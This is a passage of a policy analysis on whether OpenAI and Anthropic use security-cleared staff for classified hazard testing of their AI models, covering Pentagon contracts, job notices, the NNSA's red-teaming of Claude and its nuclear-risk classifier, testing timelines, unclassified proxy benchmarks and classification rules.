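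OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the layers of safeguards around the model, so it could presumably stop a use by making the model refuse a whole category of requests. It also said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. These powers belong to the company, and nothing in the published text gives an engineer at a military site, or a researcher in the loop, authority to halt a project while someone investigates.

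The text also does not cover how researchers would report violations. A cleared researcher who saw a red line crossed in a secret operation could not describe it to an uncleared manager. A facility clearance requires a cleared senior official, who could presumably hear the details if the government agreed that the official needed to know them. OpenAI has not said whether its researchers could take a concern to such an official, an inspector general or Congress.

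None of this is hazard testing as defined here. The three red lines restrict how the Pentagon uses the model and don't address what a member of the public could learn from it. The deployment would also make a poor test. Government testers often get versions with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI said it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off".

### Doubts about the agreement, and the March changes

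OpenAI amended the agreement within days, after widespread criticism. On March 2 it published a new clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause extended the ban to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. The NSA's classified cyber testing under the June executive order therefore presumably rests on a separate arrangement. Neither new clause mentions cleared staff.

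Critics doubted that anyone could enforce the terms. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that OpenAI had released only excerpts of the contract, and that its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, told one questioner she had no obligation to share the wording. Alan Rozenshtein, a former attorney in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that only publishing the contract would clear the matter up. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded the NSA.

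Some of these critics have interests of their own. The Intercept disclosed that Carson co-founded a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, and that the outlet itself is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles. The critics' main request, to see the contract, is still reasonable.

Most of the criticism concerned surveillance, but two points apply directly to the cleared staff. The Intercept noted that OpenAI had not explained how its technical experts could oversee an organization with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. It also cited a CNBC report that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. If that is right, the cleared researchers can advise and improve the safeguards, but they don't have the final say in a dispute about a particular operation.

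A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, objected that the word "intentionally" would let the military call any surveillance a mistake. The word would also make a monitor's job harder, because a researcher might be able to show from the logs that an analyst had searched for Americans but could rarely prove that the analyst meant to.

### What OpenAI is hiring for

OpenAI's job notices give a better idea of the functions it is building than its announcements do, though they don't show how many people it has cleared or whether it filled the posts. It has advertised several posts, including the San Francisco security officer described earlier. Its *Head of Industrial Security* post, listed on a job board in September 2025, covered building and accrediting secure facilities and managing clearances with DCSA.

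OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* handles clearance requests, briefings and visits to classified sites. The job notice mentions a "high-volume operational queue", which could come from a large cleared workforce or from a few dozen people who visit many agencies. OpenAI said the security team's purpose is to support government customers and protect sensitive information.

One of the notices, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, does include authority to "stop or escalate activity that would violate security requirements". The manager runs security for sensitive intelligence and for special access programs, which are government projects with tighter controls than their classification level alone would require. If a model produced a workable weapon design, the manager could insist that the transcript be kept in a safe, but someone else would decide whether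 to release the model.

OpenAI also recruits staff to review how government customers use its systems. Its April 2026 job notice for a *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)* includes setting criteria for high-risk defense and intelligence uses and helping to monitor the effects of deployed systems. The notice lists no clearance requirement. Perhaps OpenAI can set the general criteria without classified information and leave the classified details to others, but someone without a clearance could not examine a classified use closely.

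Other posts are closer to hazard assessment. OpenAI's *National Security Risk Mitigation Lead, Global Affairs* leads partnerships to evaluate risks in areas such as cyber and weapons of mass destruction, "in coordination with government experts". Its *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* responds to recent government orders for "classified benchmarking", a description that fits the June executive order. The person hired would manage relations with the government's testers and help ensure that the findings inform OpenAI's safeguards and preparedness decisions. OpenAI lists a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence as something that would help a candidate thrive, but not as a strict requirement.

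This is close to the liaison position on the scale set out earlier. The lead handles the relationship, while OpenAI's Safety Systems and Security teams "will often own the substantive design, execution, and interpretation of evaluations". It's unclear from the notice whether anyone on those teams has a clearance, so they may depend on whatever unclassified results the government returns.

In another job notice, OpenAI seeks a head of government cyber integration to advise on hazard evaluations with the NSA and other agencies, and also on which government customers to pursue and how to get cyber models to them. The same person could therefore hear a government tester's concerns and discuss a sale to another agency. The Research and Safety teams remain responsible for measuring what a model can do.

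Some clearance requirements don't fit either purpose neatly. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)* must be able to hold a clearance, and looks for users who try to misuse the products for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Studying what people do with a model after release may reveal a hazard that the tests missed. A clearance might help if the government wanted to warn the company about a particular group, although the job notice doesn't give that as the reason.

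### Anthropic's testing and customer work

Anthropic linked clearances to hazard testing more directly than OpenAI did. Its job notice *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, which a job board carried in February 2025, tied the post to the government's industrial security program and to testing "with government agencies" for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other national security risks. The officer would help design secure rooms for sensitive intelligence, track classified documents and manage clearance requests, for a salary of $340,000 to $400,000. The company was evidently preparing for classified work on its own premises, partly because of this testing.

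The notice still describes joint work. Anthropic already had a testing partnership with the NNSA at the time. Government staff probed its models in a secure environment and, as Anthropic later explained, gave the company nuclear risk indicators at a classification level its team could receive. A security officer would be useful for such a partnership even if no Anthropic employee ever graded an answer against nuclear secrets.

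The strongest hint that cleared staff use classified data to test their own company's models is in Anthropic's July 2025 job notice, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*. The person hired would build tests of how much AI helps with nuclear tasks and contribute to "nuclear risk assessments that directly inform AI model release decisions". Anthropic listed the challenge of "working with highly classified nuclear data" among the job's attractions. Someone who used such data to judge Anthropic's model, Claude, before release would be doing almost exactly the work that the in-house alternative proposes for cleared staff.

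But the notice doesn't connect the two. It doesn't specify whose classified data the person would use, where, or for which duties. Several duties, such as spotting illicit nuclear programs from sensor data and improving detection with intelligence from several sources, have little to do with Claude's hazards. The team also tests its models through partnerships with government laboratories, so the employee might see classified material only as a guest at one of them. Anthropic asked for an ability to work with classified information but did not list an active clearance as a requirement. The notice doesn't show that Anthropic hired anyone, or that anyone it hired did this work.

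By August 2026, the stated purpose had more to do with serving government customers. Anthropic's job listing *Personnel Security Management Specialist* described a team that manages the company's facility clearances and its classified contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Anthropic said the role was critical to supporting classified government work. The specialist would be only the second person hired for the industrial security team since the program began, though two administrators could look after many more cleared employees.

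Anthropic has advertised both compliance and policy jobs for people with clearances. A clearance was an advantage for the public-sector compliance job, which involved getting Anthropic's products authorized for government use. The policy job covered both "model testing and deployment for national security", and Anthropic looked for candidates with a current or recent Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive intelligence. The company also has customers that do classified work. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that the agency would probably keep receiving Anthropic's models despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

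Anthropic makes serious hazard judgments itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside evaluators contributed to its risk findings and its decision to launch. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A company can reach such a conclusion without clearances, using its own scientists and the open literature.

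### Whether either company makes classified judgments in-house

None of these announcements or job notices describes a cleared OpenAI or Anthropic employee checking the company's own model against classified information on company premises. Anthropic's nuclear post comes closest. On this evidence, neither company is publicly known to make classified hazard judgments in-house. This finding doesn't cover Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, whose arrangements may be quite different.

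Secrecy limits the finding, especially for small operations. The results of a classified test would be secret, and the sponsoring agency might want to keep the agreement secret too. If three former weapons scientists on Anthropic's payroll spent a week each month in a vault comparing printed answers with a reference document, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

A large program would be harder to hide because it would need a steady supply of weapons experts and perhaps a lot of classified computing hardware. These experts are scarce enough that a company would probably have to advertise for them. If OpenAI has such a team, it also has a reason to mention it, since it has twice cited its cleared researchers to reassure the public about government work. The lack of any announcement is therefore modest evidence against a large in-house program at OpenAI, and very little evidence against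 a small one at either company.

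## Whether in-house clearance shortens the testing cycle

The main practical argument for in-house clearance is speed. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described pre-release testing, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release. If each turn of the cycle takes weeks, the developer gets very few of them. The argument for using cleared staff goes like this:

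1. Models and their safeguards change faster than outside tests come back.
2. Much of the delay comes from handing work back and forth between the company and the government.
3. A cleared team at the company would remove that delay.

AI models change quickly, but it is harder to tell how much of the testing delay comes from handing tests to the government, because nobody has published the dates that would show it. A cleared in-house team would still wait for the government at some steps and would introduce a few new delays.

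### How quickly test results go out of date

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Three weeks later it launched Claude Opus 5.5, on the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A month-long test of Mythos 5.1 that began at its launch would have ended after Opus 5.5 went on sale. Developers also don't always wait for outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

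An old test result is more misleading the more the new model differs from the one tested. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* isn't a hazard test, but it illustrates this by scoring several models on the same 99 drug-research problems. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2 percent of the credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5 percent. Anyone relying on the GPT-5.6 Sol score would have badly underestimated the Astra models, but GPT-6 Astra's score was a very good guide to its update's. A full classified test of every release therefore seems wasteful if a quick check can show which releases are large improvements.

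Some results also stay useful after the company replaces the model they came from. If government experts identify the kinds of questions that suggest a user is designing a weapon, the company can watch for those questions in any model it runs. The longest publicly documented external testing cycle ended with a result of this kind.

### Anthropic and the NNSA

In April 2024, staff of the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment, trying to get dangerous information out of it. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before.

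Two months after the tests began, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November Axios reported that the pilot would run until February 2025, which allowed the NNSA to test the newer model too. The agency may have started testing it well before November, but clearly continued long after its release. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff were allowed to see the list and used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

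The NNSA and Anthropic still had to find out whether the classifier worked, but the NNSA had secrets to keep and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

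Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025), sixteen months after the NNSA began testing.

In the test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed weapons queries, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons queries. With 300 prompts, that would mean about 220 weapons queries, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 harmless prompts.

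Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged between 3 and 4 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, yet it would flag more than 300 in 10,000. Real conversations may also be harder to label than synthetic ones, which is another reason to treat the result of zero false alarms with some caution.

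Early deployment supported this. Anthropic ran the classifier on part of its traffic, and it wrongly flagged some conversations that discussed nuclear weapons only in relation to events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some Anthropic red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well with real traffic, but it gave no error rates for deployment, so outsiders can't compare its performance there with its test results.

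### What a cleared team could have sped up

In-house clearance is most likely to save time in checking labels. In each round, Anthropic sent results to the NNSA and waited for an answer. A cleared employee who knew the reasons behind the indicators could have graded the same prompts that afternoon and, with the NNSA's permission, told the engineers which labels were wrong. The employee might also have been able to look at real conversations, within Anthropic's privacy rules, and found the problem with Middle East news before deployment. But Anthropic hasn't said how many rounds there were or how long they took. If they took three weeks out of the sixteen months, a cleared team would have made little difference to the total.

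The year of red-teaming offers much more time to save, but it's unclear why it took that long. The physics may have been difficult, the NNSA may have had few people to spare, or it may have lost time by moving on to a second model partway through. A company team could have helped with some of this by adding testers and starting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while colleagues were still training it. But its weapons experts would first have needed clearances. If Anthropic had applied for Top Secret clearances on the day the NNSA started, and each had taken the recent average of 243 days, the team would have missed the first eight months.

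A clearance would probably have saved less time on the list of indicators, because the NNSA had to decide what it could safely share, and company staff can't declassify anything. Cleared staff could have told the agency which indicators the engineers would find usable, and perhaps saved it a draft. Once Anthropic's team had the list, it could build the classifier without seeing the secrets the NNSA had left out.

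Anthropic said that bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than the project's technical work. This is the best evidence that the hand-over slows testing, but it is one company's account of what was difficult, and difficult work doesn't always take the longest.

Outside testing can also go through several rounds without much trouble. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's safeguards before and after deployment, and how its engineers used the findings to fix them. These testers were outside the company too, but they could tell the engineers what they had found. Perhaps secrecy was the main obstacle in the nuclear case, and the distance between the two organizations mattered less. If so, in-house clearance would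 only move the obstacle inside the company.

### Counting rounds in a 30-day window

An invented example shows how much depends on where the delay is. Suppose a developer has 30 days before release, the longest period of government access under the June executive order. Each round of testing has a hand-over, the test itself, and a classification review that decides what the engineers may hear. The number of complete rounds is:

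rounds = 30 ÷ (days for hand-over + days for test + days for review), rounded down

The calculation assumes that a cleared team eliminates the hand-over completely and changes nothing else. The first assumption overstates the time the team would save.

| Invented case | Hand-over | Test | Review | Rounds with hand-over | Rounds without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow hand-over | 5 days | 4 days | 3 days | 2 | 4 |
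| Slow review | 1 day | 4 days | 7 days | 2 | 2 |

If the hand-over to government takes five days of a 12-day testing round, removing it shortens the round to seven days and doubles the number of rounds the developer can fit in. If the hand-over takes only one day, the round still lasts 11 days and the developer gains no extra round. In the second case, the developer would do better to ask the government for a faster review than to build a secure room.

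A delay at the start also matters. If the cleared team in the first case must first spend ten days loading the model onto a classified system, it has 20 days left and completes two rounds, the same number as outside testers with no delay. If the outside testers also lose ten days, they complete only one round, and the cleared team is ahead again.

The example leaves out the time engineers need to make repairs between rounds, which could easily be the slowest part. It also counts every round as equally useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A company may learn less from four quick rounds with the same fifty questions than from two slow rounds with good new ones.

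Nobody outside the process can tell how long each step of testing actually takes. CBS News reported that under the executive order's cyber framework, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether they took part. If the companies and agencies published only the dates on which each model, result and review changed hands, they would reveal very few secrets and settle most of the question of whether in-house clearance shortens the cycle.

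### Delays that a clearance doesn't remove

A cleared team that puts secrets into its prompts needs a new copy of the model on its classified system each time the model changes. The Pentagon's experience suggests that this can be slow. In May 2026 the department made deals with major technology companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, but it was unclear when the models would be available there (Obis, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*). The following month, Trump gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that national security staff would no longer have weaker models than the public (White House, 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*).

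Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy had already set a target of getting the latest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He also asked for quicker "authority to operate" reciprocity, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Under such reciprocity, one office accepts another's security approval of a system without repeating the work.

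Thirty days would be far too slow for a hazard test. It would use up the whole window in the example above, and the Pentagon starts counting at public release, when a pre-release test should already be over. The target shows that officials consider thirty days fast, but it is a poor guide to how long a testing team would wait, because a copy for ten testers should be easier to set up than a service for the whole military.

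Loading may get easier. On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process Secret information and Restricted Data. It was the first cloud authorized to do this across the agency's enterprise. The NNSA built it to connect its own laboratories, plants and sites. If the NNSA also let a developer's cleared staff use it, the developer might not have to buy classified hardware for nuclear tests. The NNSA's own testers would benefit at least as much, so a faster cloud would improve external escalation too.

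The team could avoid loading the model by keeping secrets out of its prompts, but a government tester with an account could do the same.

The results also need a review before anyone can share them, whoever produced them. Princeton CITP describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A cleared tester's notes on which of a model's answers are correct would be more sensitive than a student's guess, because an expert would have confirmed the answers.

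Reviewing the notes might take an hour if the agency authorized someone at the company to do it, and much longer if they had to be reviewed in Washington, where there could be a backlog. A developer would be wise to agree with the agency on who will review the notes before spending money on a vault.

Staffing could be the main limit on testing speed. The government's civilian testing center hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If outside tests are slow because government has too few testers, company staff could relieve the shortage at the company's expense. But they would also produce more results for government officials to review, and if five developers each had a team sending in notes every afternoon, the queue would probably get longer.

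Mingyan Liu, who wants independent research centers to assess models under the executive order, conceded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that putting an assessor between developers and agencies takes time and resources. She thought this was manageable because the centers she named already have secure facilities and technical staff. A developer new to classified work would have to build both first.

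### Tests that need no clearance

A company can avoid both the hand-over and the classification review if it finds a proxy, an unclassified test whose results track the hazard closely enough. In the invented example, a one-day proxy would allow 30 rounds before release, and no one would need a clearance to run it.

One widely used benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is named for this purpose. The version in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The model under review answered 78.1 percent of the biology questions and 64.6 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, the lowest scores of the four models compared. A developer can get a result like this quickly and use it to see whether a new model knows much more than the last one.

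Multiple-choice questions test what a model remembers, but someone who wants to make a weapon needs more than that. *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing factual recall instead of scenarios that a person could act on, and reports a significant gap between automated scores and real-world risk. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, used a statistical method to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each model is. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks no longer provide useful information, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risks. A developer that ran only the easy questions every day could miss those gains.

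Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released a newer attempt, DualChem, on October 28, 2026. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the government's testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. DualChem uses realistic questions with ambiguous purposes, whereas most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of synthesizing a protein, where the same process could lead to a good material or a bad one.

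Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the question set. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Their ratings of each question's seriousness differed significantly from the experts' ratings. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

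The findings on refusals are probably the most useful to a developer, because its engineers can act on them at once. *CyberDualEval* (2026) points to a similar weakness in cybersecurity, where current models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. It divides 430 tasks into three phases, from analyzing a vulnerability to writing an attack that exploits it, and measures how much a model's answer reduces an attacker's remaining work. Anyone at the company can read these results and discuss them with the engineer fixing the problem.

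DualChem can't show whether a model knows what the government keeps secret, because its questions don't depend on classified answers. It also has no obvious score above which a model counts as dangerous. A model with 67 percent accuracy might be harmless if it fails on every step that stops real weapons makers, or alarming if it gets those steps right. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a hazard test should measure how a model changes a credible route to harm, compared with the tools a person already has.

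The benchmark tests models on their own, so it can't directly measure how much they help people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as a control group on biology tasks done at a computer. Yet the models often did better alone than the beginners did using them. A model's score may therefore overstate how well a beginner would do with it, at least until beginners learn to use it better.

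Developers could test faster if they held the proxy questions themselves, but if they tuned their models against those questions every day, the scores would soon mean less. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test more than the subject. Scale therefore held back the DualChem data to keep models from seeing it. If Scale or the testing center kept the questions and ran them on request, developers would again have to hand over their models, though without a classification review.

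A proxy can also take a long time to build. Scale and the center announced their partnership in February 2025, twenty months before DualChem appeared. The NNSA and Anthropic took sixteen months to go from the first test to a classifier. Scale expects to repeat the process in other fields, and the next benchmark may well be quicker to build.

For nuclear weapons, the choice of questions is much narrower because so much of the important information is Restricted Data. Cleared experts could still run an unclassified test and a classified one on the same five models. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, the company could use the unclassified test every day and call on the experts when a score jumped. The experts would have to repeat the comparison periodically, since a new model might improve on the classified material without improving on the public material.

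## Whether in-house clearance gives evaluators fuller context

The other practical argument for in-house clearance is that a cleared employee could have more of the context needed to judge a model's answers than either an uncleared colleague or a government expert. Company staff know how they trained the model, how to get its best performance and which safeguards are switched on, while government experts know which details matter to a weapon and what adversaries are attempting.

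Suppose a model gives a vague answer to a question about weapons. A government physicist can see that the answer is useless, but may not know whether the model is ignorant, is politely refusing, or would do much better with more time to reason. A company engineer could find out in an hour, but couldn't tell whether a better answer was dangerous. The argument for in-house clearance is that one cleared employee can do both jobs. Few people are trained in both, so the work would usually require a weapons specialist and a machine-learning engineer who both hold clearances and can talk freely in the same room.

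### What outside evaluators are missing

Outside evaluators lack much of the company's context. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published evaluation reports, standards and research to classify the access outside evaluators get. It concluded that they get inconsistent access to models, limited and often unverifiable information about them, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days.

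Many evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but can't examine its internal workings. Some also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helps them distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from a lack of knowledge. Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper access for models with large jumps in ability. One form is access to log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word and make results less dependent on chance.

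A model may give a dangerous answer only occasionally, so a tester can miss it by chance. If it does so once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 500 times has about a 39 percent chance of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists very low query limits among the obstacles evaluators face. Companies also update models partway through an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. An employee would at least know whom to ask about such changes.

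Both papers describe outside evaluators in general, most of whom work without classified information. American government testers frequently get versions of models with reduced safeguards, which solves part of the problem. Neither paper describes a cleared government expert who misjudged a model because they lacked company information, so it's unclear how much a cleared employee would add to a classified test.

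The company could also tell the government more about its model. What it knows about the model is a trade secret that it can choose to share under a non-disclosure agreement, but it has no such choice with the government's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, reading rooms at the company and interfaces that allow deeper tests without handing over the model itself. They acknowledge some risks, such as log-probabilities revealing a model's size and architecture, or evaluators who study the safety filters learning how to get past them. But these risks seem easier to manage than those of storing weapons secrets at an AI company.

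*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside evaluators' access depends on the developer's discretion. A developer that refuses to tell the NNSA how it trained a model might still tell ten of its own cleared employees.

### One sensitive answer, step by step

Suppose a company hires a former weapons scientist and the government clears her for hazard testing. She is reading answers that an unreleased model gave on the company's ordinary servers when she notices that one sentence in a long answer matches something she has seen only in classified documents. She now has to act on it. Uncleared testers read the same answer last week and passed over the sentence. Supporters of in-house clearance expect cleared staff to catch material that uncleared testers miss.

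A cleared evaluator can't tell an uncleared engineer that a sentence in a model's transcript is right if doing so would confirm classified information. The eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the NISPOM, requires an employee who paraphrases or restates classified information to mark the new version to match the source. If the engineer has the transcript open, saying "line 14 is correct" would be enough to restate the classified information.

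For nuclear weapons information, even a hint is risky. eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* forbids people with access from confirming the accuracy or classification status of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the original text. The same reasoning applies to a private transcript, though it probably isn't open literature. A cleared evaluator should therefore avoid even saying "I can't discuss line 14", since that hints that the line contains classified information.

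If an evaluator is testing under a classified contract, what she may say depends largely on the overseeing agency's written guidance. The agency may let the company help draft it, and a sensible company would ask to let her tell engineers details such as the general subject of a bad answer or how many answers in a batch failed.

If an evaluator thinks a model's answer may be classified, and it came from work outside any classified contract, she must protect it as classified, mark it as awaiting a decision and send it to the interested agency. The agency may well decide that it isn't classified, since the government doesn't normally control what a model works out from public data. But the eCFR text sets no deadline for that decision, and she must keep protecting the answer until the agency decides.

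She also can't add the example to the model's training data. Engineers often teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Uncleared people could read the example there, and they would learn from its label that an expert thought it dangerous. Under eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information*, a company may disclose classified information only to cleared employees who need it for a classified contract. The company must also verify that it uses the information only for an authorized government purpose. Making a commercial chatbot safer isn't obviously such a purpose, so the agreement with the agency should list it as one.

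She could instead write substitute examples about the broader subject, at a level the agency approves, much as Anthropic generated test prompts from the NNSA's examples. The model might then refuse the original question too, but she would have to check.

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the Pentagon plans to have copies of commercial models trained on classified data in accredited data centers. Until now, models could read such data but not learn from it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reported that company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. These copies are for military use. If a developer trained a public chatbot's safeguards in the same way, users might be able to extract the secrets.

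The scientist must also move the log to approved storage or an authorized classified system. If she asks a colleague to move one transcript out of 500, the colleague learns which one matters, so moving the whole batch may be better. She must date her working notes, mark every page and destroy them when she no longer needs them. When the contract ends, the company must return the government's material, though it can normally keep copies for two years. Testers who want to compare a new model with older classified results may need permission to keep those results longer.

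### When the answer is already on an ordinary server

Moving the log isn't enough, because the model gave its answer on an ordinary server. If the agency decides that the answer is classified, the company has a spill, meaning classified information on a system not authorized to hold it. The company can't rule out access just because nobody opened the file, since the NISPOM, in eCFR, defines access as the "ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information.

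Copies of the sensitive answer could be in the test database, its backups, a results dashboard, a meeting slide and transcripts saved for training the next model. Someone has to find and remove them all. Unless the people who run those systems are cleared, they will learn from the deletion request which answer was sensitive. The model can still produce the answer again after every copy has been deleted.

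The NISPOM covers employees who download leaked secrets, but it doesn't mention a model that arrives at a secret by combining public papers. Before testing starts, the company and the agency should agree on what happens to the model if it does this. Otherwise the scientist's discovery could hold up a release while lawyers argue over whether the company may keep running the model on ordinary servers.

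If the company had relied only on its uncleared testers, none of this would have happened. They would have left the transcript where it was, and the secret would have been just as exposed without anyone at the company knowing.

### Telling engineers what to block

The engineers still need to fix the model. For this they would usually get a tear-line, which gives the substance of a classified report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational details. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the standard rules and requires a tear-line's facts and judgments to be consistent with the original report.

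An intelligence agency that wants a tear-line from another agency can propose its own wording, but the agency that produced the report must approve it. Routine requests generally require a response within seven days, and requests about an imminent threat require one within 24 hours. An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal. The directive doesn't give companies a right to ask, so a developer would need an agency to ask for it, and a finding about weapons physics might not count as an intelligence report.

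Tear-lines work best when the secret is how the government learned something. For example, an agency can warn that a group is looking for certain equipment without revealing whose phone it tapped. Tear-lines work less well for hazard tests, because the information in the test is often secret.

A harmless example shows the problem. Suppose a soft-drink company wants a chatbot to protect its recipe, whose secret ingredient is nutmeg. It could give the chatbot's engineers any of these instructions:

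| Instruction | What the engineers learn | Effect on ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse questions about drink recipes | Almost nothing | Home cooks lose a useful tool |
| Refuse questions about spices in drinks | The secret is probably a spice | Fewer people lose out |
| Refuse questions about nutmeg in drinks | The secret is nutmeg | Hardly anyone notices |

The most precise instruction does the least harm to ordinary users, but it reveals the recipe to every engineer who reads it. Customers could also work it out by noticing that the chatbot will discuss cinnamon but not nutmeg. A safeguard therefore has to block other topics as well as the secret itself.

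Governments also restrict access to their own lists of secrets. The State Department's guide to what it classifies is itself Confidential, according to FindLaw's *§ 22.9.6 Derivative classification*. The Energy Department's rules in eCFR require agencies to limit the circulation of its classification guides, including unclassified material on guide topics, to people who need them.

In-house clearance could help a company choose how broad a safeguard should be. A weapons specialist knows how much the safeguard must cover to hide the secret, and an engineer knows how many legitimate users it would block. If both are cleared, they can try several versions in an afternoon. If only the specialist is cleared, she has to reject the engineer's proposals without explaining why, and a series of rejections could reveal the secret.

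The cleared engineer could then make the repair himself. But engineers normally review each other's changes, and he couldn't tell an uncleared reviewer why he had chosen those particular limits. The barrier to sharing information would move from between the company and the government to inside the engineering team.

The uncleared engineers are still free to tell the cleared scientist everything they know about the model, and she can use it to ask better questions and interpret the answers, but she can tell them very little in return. In-house clearance is therefore likely to improve the testing more than the repairs, unless the people who make the repairs are cleared too.

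### What a cleared employee may not hear

So far I have assumed that the scientist knows what the government knows. Her clearance doesn't guarantee that, because the need-to-know rule still applies. Under one rule in the eCFR, someone who already holds the information decides whether she needs it. Under a separate eCFR rule, agency heads, through their designees, identify which missions and people require access.

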